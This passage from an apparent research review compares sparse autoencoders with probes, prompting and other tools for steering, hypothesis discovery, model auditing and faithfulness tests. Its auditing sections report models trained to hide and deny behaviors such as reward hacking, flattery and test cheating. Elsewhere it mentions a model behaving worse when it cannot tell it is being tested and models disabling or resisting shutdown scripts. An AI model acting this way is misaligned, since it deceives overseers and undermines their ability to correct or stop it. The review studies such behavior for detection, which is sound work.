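The abstract reports that selection by Δ Token Confidence improves on selection by output score by 52.52%, but the scores in the table give improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, an average of about 30%. The larger figure seems to be a difference in percentage points. Compared with the unselected latents, selection by Δ Token Confidence improved scores by 146%, 133% and 104%, and selection by output score improved them by 75%, 70% and 80%. The average gap between the two sets of percentages is 52.52 points.

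The improvement was also less consistent than Wang and colleagues claim. Selection by output score did better for three of the 15 combinations of model and design, most clearly for Gated SAEs on Gemma-2-9B (0.389 against 0.143). Keeping the best of several tiers probably also inflates the results somewhat, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Still, selecting latents by what they do to the output at least roughly doubled the steering score on every model, a much larger effect than one would expect from choosing an SAE by its interpretability score.

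*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested the more common approach of picking the latents whose activations are most strongly associated with the desired behavior. This approach was not consistently the best across several methods and tasks. Latents whose directions resemble that of a probe for the behavior steered about equally well, so a short list of top scorers can leave out useful latents when a concept has split across several latents.

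### What the vanishing correlation shows

Wang and colleagues found that interpretability no longer predicted steering after selection. The October 2025 version of their study compares the interpretability score with the steering gain, the percentage by which selection improved an SAE's steering, and finds a tau of −0.07. The version published in 2026 compares the interpretability score with the steering score after selection and finds a tau of 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22.

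Even if interpretability has zero correlation with the gain from selection, it may still correlate with the steering score itself. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable SAE's from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100% and the other's is 200%. Because the gain is divided by the original score, SAEs that start with high scores tend to have smaller gains.

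The published comparison doesn't have this problem. It suggests that someone who already selects latents by their effect learns little from the SAE's interpretability score. The interval reaches 0.22, so a weak link remains possible. TopK SAEs were an exception, with a tau of 0.47, but one such value among 14 subgroups could be chance.

Wang and colleagues go further and write that for the most effective latents, interpretability is at best irrelevant and possibly harmful. Their data can't show this, because the interpretability score in the comparison is the average over all 100 latents of an SAE. They didn't compare the descriptions of the selected latents with those of the rest. Selection also leaves fewer latents to average over, which makes the steering score noisier. That noise would weaken the correlation even if the underlying link were unchanged.

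### Better descriptions narrow the gap

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found evidence that a good match between a latent and a concept does help with steering. Instead of descriptions from a language model, they used tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the tag could be predicted from the share of a post's words on which the latent was active. After dropping rare tags and any latents with low output scores, they steered Gemma-2-9B with the latents from the 50 best matches per site.

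For several sites, the latents steered about as well as LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights and scored 0.615 on average in *AxBench*. They still steered less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is hard to beat because the model was trained to follow instructions.

Leaving out the output-score filter made only a modest difference. The latents chosen by the matching procedure steered better than random ones even when both groups kept their original descriptions, so the improvement doesn't come only from clearer labels. In this study, latents that were good detectors of a human label also tended to have the corresponding effect on the text.

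However, the comparison with LoRA is biased in the SAE's favor. The test includes only tags that some latent matched well, while the LoRA scores come from the concepts and layers of *AxBench*. Prompting also did better on the Stack Exchange tags than on the *AxBench* concepts, which suggests the tags are easier. The scores are also somewhat uncertain because the judge sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to an answer that was clearly about the tag.

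Jørgensen and Hansen also found little difference in steering between SAEs with an L0 of about 10 and denser ones. They contrast this with Wang and colleagues' findings, but the two don't conflict directly. The tau of 0.54 at an L0 of 50 means the two rankings agree more closely among sparse SAEs, which doesn't imply that sparse SAEs steer better.

### One concept, opposite goals

Even a latent with a perfect description and a strong effect is useful only for some goals. For example, Lamsiyah and colleagues compare two 2026 methods that treat the language of a text in opposite ways.

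LangSAE, by Kim and colleagues, is for search across languages. A search system represents each document as a vector and looks for the documents closest to the query. If the vectors also encode language, an English question about vaccines may end up closer to an English page about something else than to a French page with the answer. LangSAE therefore removes the components associated with language. CLaS-Bench, by Gurgurov and colleagues, tests how well researchers can make Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language, which requires making the same information stronger. A latent for French would get the same interpretability score in both cases.

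On CLaS-Bench, which scores both the language and the relevance of the answer, difference-in-means reached 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The best setting was in layer 20 for the raw activations and layer 25 for the SAE, so Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the result shows an advantage for the raw-activation procedure as a whole but doesn't establish that the SAE caused the gap.

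The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the method. In a 2026 experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, intervening on the parts of Gemma-2-2B that are involved in sentiment raised the model's F1 on film reviews by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 points with another.

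## Discovery and auditing: usefulness when the concept is not known in advance

The probing, unlearning and steering tests started from a concept researchers could name, such as spam or baseball, and measured how well SAE latents handled it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such tests miss what SAEs are best at. A supervised method will usually do better on a concept people can already name, because they have many other ways to work with it. An SAE should be more useful when researchers are trying to find the concept, as when they ask what makes people click on a headline.

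A familiar concept can still count as unknown here. A researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

Peng and colleagues first gave their paper a stronger title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They dropped the second half in the published version, where they say that SAEs may still become competitive on known concepts.

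### Finding out what predicts clicks

Their main evidence is a method called HypotheSAEs, from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. It starts from a collection of texts that each come with a number or label, such as headlines and their clicks, and has three steps:

1. Turn each text into an embedding and train an SAE on the embeddings.
2. Use a statistical model to pick the latents that best predict the clicks.
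3. For each of these latents, have a language model compare texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't activate it at all, and describe the difference.

Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more clicks. Movva and colleagues compared the method with topic models, short word sequences, prompting a language model, and picking features directly from the embeddings. On artificial datasets with known answers, its F1 score was at least 0.06 higher than the alternatives' scores. On real data, it produced about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses and used 10 to 100 times less computation than recent methods based on language models.

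These results are good against several baselines, but the same five people wrote both papers, so the results are not independent evidence for the argument. HypotheSAEs also avoids a difficulty that affects most uses of SAEs. The goal is to learn about the headlines rather than a network, so it doesn't matter whether any network relies on the concept. The method's output is the description of the concept, so an interpretability score is more relevant here than it is for steering.

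Peng and colleagues add that researchers can check a hypothesis without the SAE. A language model can label every headline for the concept, and the researchers can test whether the labels predict clicks. If a "protest" latent misses a third of the protest headlines, the new labels cover the missed ones, whereas the same fault directly worsens the result in classification or steering.

This check catches wrong hypotheses but not missing ones. An SAE can miss most of the rare features, as Korznikov and colleagues found on artificial activations. When researchers already know which concept they want, a classifier's low accuracy alerts them that it may be missing, but researchers looking for unknown concepts get no such warning.

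Peng and colleagues' other main example comes from work by Lindsey and colleagues on how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began the second line, which suggests that it had planned the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this by intervening on the model.

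### Whether the distinction explains the negative results

The distinction covers the failures in probing, steering and unlearning, but Peng and colleagues' reasons explain only some of them. The first reason is that an SAE's reconstruction loses information. This loss should matter less when labels are scarce, yet SAE probes brought no gain there either. The second is that developers train chat models to follow instructions, which favors prompting over steering but doesn't explain why a supervised method that adds a single direction also beat SAE latents in *AxBench*.

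Whether a concept is known in advance is a reasonable guide to choosing a tool, but it doesn't explain every failure. Latents that are imprecise or missing from the dictionary would be a problem in either case.

A stricter test is to give a discovery task to an SAE and to a strong competitor. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, did this for model diffing, which means finding out how the behavior of two models differs without knowing what to look for. They collected answers from both models to 1,000 prompts from real conversations and compared two methods:

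- The SAE method, adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), runs all the answers through a third model that has an SAE. It picks the latents that are active much more often on one model's answers, and a language model turns them into hypotheses.
- The method without an SAE asks a language model to list the differences between each pair of answers, groups similar differences and summarizes each group.

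| Models compared | Found by both | Found by one or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B before and after training on risky financial advice | the trained model gives harmful advice | only the method without an SAE noticed much shorter answers (68 tokens on average instead of 496) |
| Gemma-2-9B before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | the trained model gives shorter, less detailed answers | neither found the assumption about gender |
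| two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | the newer version uses more tables | only the SAE method explicitly reported more mathematical notation |

A language model then judged the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The two methods were about equal in how often a hypothesis applied, how often it identified the right model and how interesting it was. The SAE's hypotheses were more literal. For example, it described the tables in Gemini's answers as more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table in plain text.

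Whether an SAE has an advantage when the concept is unknown therefore depends on the baseline, as it did in classification. HypotheSAEs beat prompting, perhaps because its task was to find a pattern across a whole collection of texts, while the differences between two models can be found one pair of answers at a time. Kempf and colleagues could measure only the quality of the hypotheses each method produced, so their scores don't reflect the differences that both methods missed.

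### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one group trains a language model to have a hidden behavior and to deny having it. A second group, which doesn't know what the behavior is, investigates the model and reports what it finds. The first group planted the behavior, so it can check the report.

In a 2025 study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, which was reward hacking, or getting a high training reward in ways the designers didn't intend. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, count the study among those in which tools that read activations, such as SAEs, clearly helped investigators. But four teams are too few to tell how much of the success was due to SAEs rather than to other tools or the people using them.

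People can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model as the investigator in *AuditBench*, because it can start afresh every time. They planted one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, invented citations or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in each copy of Llama-3.3-70B, using either example conversations or fictional documents that describe the behavior. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

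The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times per model with ordinary chat alone and with each of 12 additional tools. They measured a tool's value by its uplift, the success rate with the tool minus the success rate without it.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
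|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of its own. In prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer. The helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts for each use of a tool. None of the three best tools reads the model's activations.

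### What the SAE contributed

The SAE tool ran the target model on 50 fixed prompts and listed the descriptions of the most active latents. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out latents about grammar, as well as positions in the text where the latents had no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the tool helped little for any of the four ways of training the models.

The SAE did help in one case. A model trained on fictional documents was skeptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose active latents included some for AI governance and regulation. But the investigator did better with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two tools that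 had a helper model. The example is also weaker because the model was one of the 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools, including the SAE's filter.

The setup may also have put the SAE at a disadvantage. Its dictionary came from the original Llama model, not the altered copies, so it may lack latents for anything the new training introduced. The investigator also couldn't choose the prompts, so after it suspected a bias about regulation, it couldn't see which latents were active in a conversation about regulation.

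### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without an investigator. In one of these tests, a language model that knew the hidden behavior read each output of the tool and judged whether it would point someone to the behavior. Tools that did well in such tests often gave the investigator no uplift, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They found three causes:

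- **The investigator underuses the tool.** It never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.
- **The tool distracts it.** With Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. It found one behavior, agreeing with users' mistakes, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but it found another, strong concern for animal welfare, in 37 instead of 60.
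- **It draws the wrong conclusion.** One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The SAE showed active latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The third cause follows partly from the design of the test. The judge knows the hidden behavior, which makes it much easier to see why a latent for programming formats matters. The investigator has to pick that latent out of a long list without knowing the behavior.

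The gap may narrow with better investigators than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. The success rate also depended heavily on the training method. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone.

### Predicting what a changed prompt will do

Planted behaviors may also be a poor guide to the ones that models develop by themselves. Adam Karvonen, who led the work on SAEBench, and his colleagues therefore collected unexpected behaviors from unmodified models. Their system, CHIVE, gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looks for odd answers. A language model then edits the prompt in different ways and measures how often the odd behavior still occurs.

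Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 answers, it wrongly gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, although the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had caused it.

Such experiments provide questions with known answers. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and a proposed edit and estimates the probability that the edit will change the behavior. An edit counts as changing it if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by 15 or less. The predictor can also use a tool up to five times. The SAE tool shows the 15 most active latents, with their descriptions, at up to 32 positions in the text. These are the AUCs on 1,294 questions about Gemma-3-27B, for Opus and two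 other predictors:

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences. None of the tools improved any predictor's results, and more tool calls or text positions didn't change that.

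Opus, the predictor, did take the SAE's output into account. With the SAE, it changed its answer on 13% of the questions where the edit mattered and 8% of those where it didn't. Most of these changes were toward "no effect", which helped on the questions where the edit didn't matter but hurt on the others.

### Planted and natural behaviors

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviors are easier for these tools because they leave an unusual trace. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, an investigator can look for a concept that is active just before the answer begins but appears nowhere in the conversation. The `randomNum` example has no such concept. The predictor can already read the cause in the prompt but lacks the link between the parameter names and the mistake. An SAE lists the concepts that are present but doesn't show which one caused the answer.

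This is a plausible reason to doubt that success in auditing games carries over to ordinary models. However, the contrast is weaker for SAEs than Karvonen and colleagues suggest. They cite *AuditBench* as a case of clear uplift, but SAEs helped little there, even with planted behaviors.

CHIVE also doesn't directly test the claim of Peng and colleagues, because the predictor only has to judge a hypothesis it is given, so the concept is known in advance. Karvonen and colleagues reply that coming up with hypotheses is rarely the hard part. They asked older Claude models to guess the causes of four odd behaviors, which a natural-language autoencoder had already revealed, from descriptions of the behaviors alone. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. But one of the four was planning ahead in rhyming poetry, which Lindsey and colleagues had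 already published in 2025, so at least one of the models may have learned it from their work. Karvonen and colleagues also accept that generating hypotheses is valuable for finding planted behaviors or searching large numbers of conversations.

The questions cover only behaviors that occur in at least 30% of answers and have a cause that someone can change by editing the prompt. Anyone who can run the model could answer them by making that edit, so the test is only a stand-in for questions that no such experiment can answer, such as whether a model privately suspects it is being tested.

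A further analysis shows that a tool can provide real information without being useful. On 952 of the questions, a language model searched the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for clues that supported the proposed cause. It found some for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't. Used alone, the clues predicted the right answer with an AUC of 0.60, which is better than guessing. The conversation alone gave 0.77, and adding the clues raised this by only 0.001, because they mostly repeated what the predictor could already read there. A tool's score on its own therefore doesn't measure its value to an investigator, which depends on what the investigator already knows.

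## Proposals for which criterion should decide

Researchers who accept these results still disagree about which ranking to follow when two scores rank methods differently. Some would go by usefulness on a task, some by faithfulness to the network, and some by whether the same latents appear in every training run. Others think the choice of evidence depends on the claim, or that researchers should report several scores without combining them.

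### Usefulness on a task

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, argues for usefulness. For much of 2024 the researchers compared SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The SAEs improved on this measure, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The researchers learned far more from testing SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where a linear probe beat SAE probes.

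The researchers now start from a distant goal, which they call a North Star, and choose a proxy task that they can measure on current models. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task could be to suppress that behavior in a current model. Success on a good proxy task should convince them that they are closer to the goal. They try simple methods first, such as prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when these fail.

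Their main example is Anthropic's check of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from the activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. That direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind notes that the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could cause bad behavior instead of revealing it, though the researchers doubt that this happened.

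In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown did, it always complied, so they never looked at its activations. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when told this.

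A proxy task can also test understanding. If a single direction controls a model's refusals, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests, which anyone can check. Google DeepMind insists that such predictions be about behavior. Finding that a latent seems to represent test awareness is weaker evidence than finding that steering with a test-awareness direction changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

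### Tasks that stop tracking the goal

A lie detector that responds to phrases like "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives more carefully. Google DeepMind uses this example to warn against optimizing too hard for a proxy task. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that endorses the use of proxy tasks, warns of the same risk. DeepMind's remedy is to keep comparing the proxy task with the goal and to replace it when the two diverge. This comparison is difficult when the goal concerns models that don't exist yet.

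Prefilling, where an investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer, was one of the best tools in *AuditBench*. A commenter on the DeepMind post expects it to work less well on smarter models, which may detect it. The commenter would therefore test tools on models that researchers have made aware of prefilling. Another participant replied that such models are fine for testing one narrow point, but that researchers shouldn't expect to discover much by exploring them freely.

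Choosing by usefulness therefore still relies on a proxy metric, though one closer to the goal than reconstruction error. It may also lead researchers to drop methods that were helping them understand the model, since methods that read activations take more work than prompting and would have to outperform it to be continued.

### Understanding without a task

Several critics object that the most valuable discoveries don't begin with a task. One of them, Richard, argues in the comments on the post that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. Rohin replies that nearly all progress comes from smaller steps. Richard also thinks partial fixes reduce AI risk only with luck, while Rohin expects them to reduce it substantially on average.

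*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares interpretability with glassmaking in Venice around 1600. Spectacles were already very useful, and in 1609 Galileo impressed the Venetian Senate with a telescope that showed distant ships hours before anyone could see them unaided. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter.

A reader replied that Galileo was not idly curious, since he hoped to shed light on the great scientific debates of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised story is closer to DeepMind's view than the original, because Galileo had a question that an observation could help answer. But he would have kept looking at ships if he had judged telescopes only by the tasks his patrons cared about.

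The Google DeepMind team accepts that part of the field should follow its curiosity, and reports that its members disagree about how large that part should be. They think too many people already do such work because they enjoy it, and they recommend checking after about two weeks whether an exploration has led anywhere. They are firmer about the criterion than about how many people should do each kind of research, and want to use results on tasks to judge even attempts to explain a network completely.

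Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on TopK SAEs, defends such attempts in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that examining a model's mechanism can distinguish between explanations that behavior alone can't, such as whether the model is honest or only pretending to be. He also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

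Gao wants measurable progress too, but he would measure it by faithfulness. One of his tests replaces a model's activations with activations simulated from the written explanations and checks whether the model still performs well. Another checks whether a proposed circuit, the small part of a network that supposedly produces a behavior, can produce it without the rest of the network. He reports that his team's circuits have about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, while a 2022 circuit for a behavior of similar complexity had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. However, his team got these circuits by training new, sparser models, not by explaining existing ones.

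Gao also concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests he and his colleagues can think of. Such tests may be good long-term targets, but they can't help anyone choose between two methods today. A commenter doubts that the targets are reachable, because a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even a complete answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model.

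### A successful edit through an unused route

Tests of faithfulness often change something inside a network and watch the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a test can succeed for the wrong reason. They study activation patching, which copies part of the activation from one input into the network's run on another. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 from input $A$ into input $B$ gives

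$$a_B' = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

Their example is a tiny network that returns its input. It computes three hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$ from an input $x$ and outputs $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$. It would change if $h_2$ changed, but $h_2$ is always zero, so the output comes entirely from $h_3$.

Now take $x = 1$ and patch from a run with $x = 3$, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$ for $x = 1$ and $(3, 0, 3)$ for $x = 3$. The patch turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(2, 1, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 1 + 1 = 3$, as if the input had been 3, even though $h_3$ is still 1. The patch took the difference between the runs in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, and moved part of it into $h_2$, which is never active without the patch. Patching $h_1$ alone or $h_2$ alone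 would not have changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In the prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had shown that some attention heads pass on a signal about which name came first. A block of 3,072 neurons sits between these heads and the heads that use the signal, but it contributes almost nothing to this task. Its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space can't affect the rest of the model.

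The researchers used an algorithm to search the neuron block and the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, for one direction in each that makes the model choose the wrong name when they patch along it. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later components can't read, and patched again.

| What they patched | Share of the preference for the right name removed | Wrong name predicted |
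|---|---|---|
| Whole neuron block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the neuron block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, unreadable part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, unreadable part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Values above 100% mean that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. Replacing the entire neuron block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, but replacing a single direction inside the block cut that preference by almost half. Most of this effect disappeared without the direction's unreadable part, as it would in the tiny network. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect without its unreadable part, so it probably carries the signal.

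The search even found a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random numbers, so an edit can work in a component that has learned nothing about the task. Makelov and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why an earlier method for editing facts works even in layers that don't seem to store those facts.

### Measuring faithfulness without ground truth

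Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The tiny network helps show why the definition is contentious. Suppose we describe its hidden values with new axes, one of which is the "illusory" direction $v$. The activation's component along $v$ is $x/\sqrt{2}$, and the output responds to $v$ with a weight of $\sqrt{2}$, so this axis contributes exactly $x$. The contributions of the other axes sum to zero, so in this description the illusory direction accounts for the entire output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their toy example are artificial for this reason. They reply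 that in a real model, a similar change of axes would have to mix activations from different components.

The work on GPT-2 Small also relied on an earlier analysis of the heads involved in the task. For the residual stream, this analysis was needed to decide which parts of a direction count as readable, because no part is invisible to all later components. Researchers who study a new behavior usually have no such analysis.

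Interchange intervention accuracy, a common faithfulness score, measures how often a network and the simple algorithm it supposedly follows give the same output after researchers make matching changes in both. With 1,000 inputs, there are a million ordered pairs for patching a single variable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the usual solution of testing a random sample of inputs. The score can then be high even if the algorithm and the network differ on rare inputs that the sample missed.

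Better controls can reduce the uncertainty. An SAE's reconstruction of an activation $h$ leaves out an error, and an experiment that replaces $h$ with an edited reconstruction also removes that error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping it. If $z$ holds the original latent values, $z'$ the edited ones and $D$ the decoder directions, the edit is

$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

so the only change comes from the edited latents. This still doesn't rule out an unused route. Removing latents can also mislead in the other direction, because a network with a backup route may give the same answer after losing a latent it normally uses.

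### Consistency across training runs

Song and colleagues propose that researchers should prioritize consistency, which is whether an SAE finds the same features in every training run. If a latent appears with only one random seed, a conclusion about it may reflect that run more than the network. This is a practical problem, since two large SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Measuring consistency also requires no labels, no judge model and no knowledge of the true features.

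Stability doesn't establish meaning, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, and it can be a weak criterion on its own. PCA would get a perfect stability score because two runs on the same activations return the same directions, apart from their signs, as long as no two directions have equal variance. But only one of its many concepts contributed noticeably to the golden retriever prediction.

Consistency makes more sense as a minimum requirement than as a way to rank methods. But latents for rare concepts are the hardest to learn reliably, so a strict requirement would discard many of the latents needed to find rare behavior.

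### Evidence that depends on the claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues reject the idea of one criterion for everything. They distinguish four outcomes:

- recoverability, or whether a method finds the true structure where someone has specified it;
- semantic interpretability, or whether a description makes predictions that separate one latent from others;
- mechanistic faithfulness, or whether an explanation identifies computations that the model uses;
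- behavioral utility, or success on a stated task, including its side effects.

A latent might predict the sentiment of a review, steer a model toward positive reviews, or carry the model's own judgment of sentiment. Each of these is a separate claim, and a latent can satisfy one without the others. The direction in GPT-2 Small's neuron block could be useful for control even though it is a poor explanation. The survey grades the evidence for each kind of claim:

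| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The description fits the latent | a label based on selected examples that activate it | correct predictions on difficult cases and a clear difference from similar latents |
| The latent predicts an outcome | a correlation in the training data | good results on other kinds of data, with the same supervision as the baseline and checks for leaked answers |
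| The model uses the latent | a change in behavior without proper controls | tests with changed meanings, controls for reconstruction error and checks of other routes |
| The latent controls behavior | a few selected successes | fair baselines, checks for side effects and a lasting effect |

Testing recoverability requires knowing the true features, so researchers usually do it on artificial data, and the results can depend heavily on the settings. In one experiment that the survey describes, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 artificial features with 20 active latents but only 23.4% with 50.

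This approach explains many disagreements between scores, since two scores can support different claims without either being wrong. But it doesn't establish which claim a researcher should care about, or rank two methods that both have moderate evidence for the same claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues would probably accept these limits, because they intend the grades for individual claims under stated conditions, not for whole papers.

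### Several scores without a total

Karvonen and colleagues take a similar position in advising against combining SAEBench's eight scores into one number. Ghosh and colleagues' unlearning results for eight SAEs show that even equal weights are an arbitrary choice.

Averaging the raw interpretability and unlearning scores puts a JumpReLU SAE first at 0.53 (0.755 and 0.308) and a BatchTopK SAE second at 0.50 (0.831 and 0.168). The unlearning scores vary more than the interpretability scores, so differences in the average mostly reflect unlearning. If we first rescale each score so that the worst of the eight SAEs gets 0 and the best gets 1, the BatchTopK SAE comes first at 0.68 and the JumpReLU SAE drops to joint fourth at 0.50. Both averages weight the two scores equally, so the change of scale alone changes which SAE comes first.

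A list of scores doesn't determine which SAE a researcher should choose, but it can narrow the candidates. Four of the eight SAEs are worse than some other SAE on both scores, so nobody who cares only about these two qualities has a reason to pick them. Choosing among the other four requires deciding how much each quality matters. The shortlist is only as reliable as the scores, and the unlearning scores in this table changed erratically with the amount of training.

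### Two decisions

Suppose a company wants a classifier that flags dangerous requests to its chatbot, and also wants to find out whether a model it has just acquired has any unexpected behaviors. It has two SAEs for each model and has to decide which one to use, if any. These are the choices that each criterion would favor:

| Criterion | Classifier | Unfamiliar model |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | an ordinary probe, unless an SAE beats it on new kinds of requests | the tool that helps investigators find the most, with or without an SAE |
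| Faithfulness | the SAE whose latents the model relies on when it processes requests | the SAE that best identifies the causes of a behavior |
| Consistency | the SAE whose latents reappear most often | the SAE whose latents reappear most often |
| Evidence for the claim | the same choice as usefulness, because the claim is a prediction | any SAE that produces testable leads, then stricter tests for claims about causes |
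| Several scores | a shortlist | a shortlist |

For the classifier, choosing by faithfulness can give a worse result. A latent may detect dangerous requests accurately even if the model never uses it, and detection is all the company needs. Faithfulness would matter more if the company also wanted to change how the model responds. Consistency helps little. A standard linear probe with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution for a given dataset, so training would produce the same probe every time, whether or not it classified well.

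The unfamiliar model is a harder case because nobody can measure how much a tool misses in it. The company could plant known behaviors in copies of the model and compare how many of these behaviors investigators find with each SAE, although natural behaviors may be harder to find.

An SAE might have a latent for a political bias that shows up in only a few conversations, and this latent might not reappear in other training runs. Someone who puts consistency first would discard it. An investigator who cares about usefulness would treat it as a lead and ask the model about the topic directly. If the answers showed the bias, the latent's instability would no longer matter. But to report that the latent causes the bias, a company would need the controls for a claim about mechanism, including a check that editing the latent doesn't work through a pathway the model normally leaves unused.
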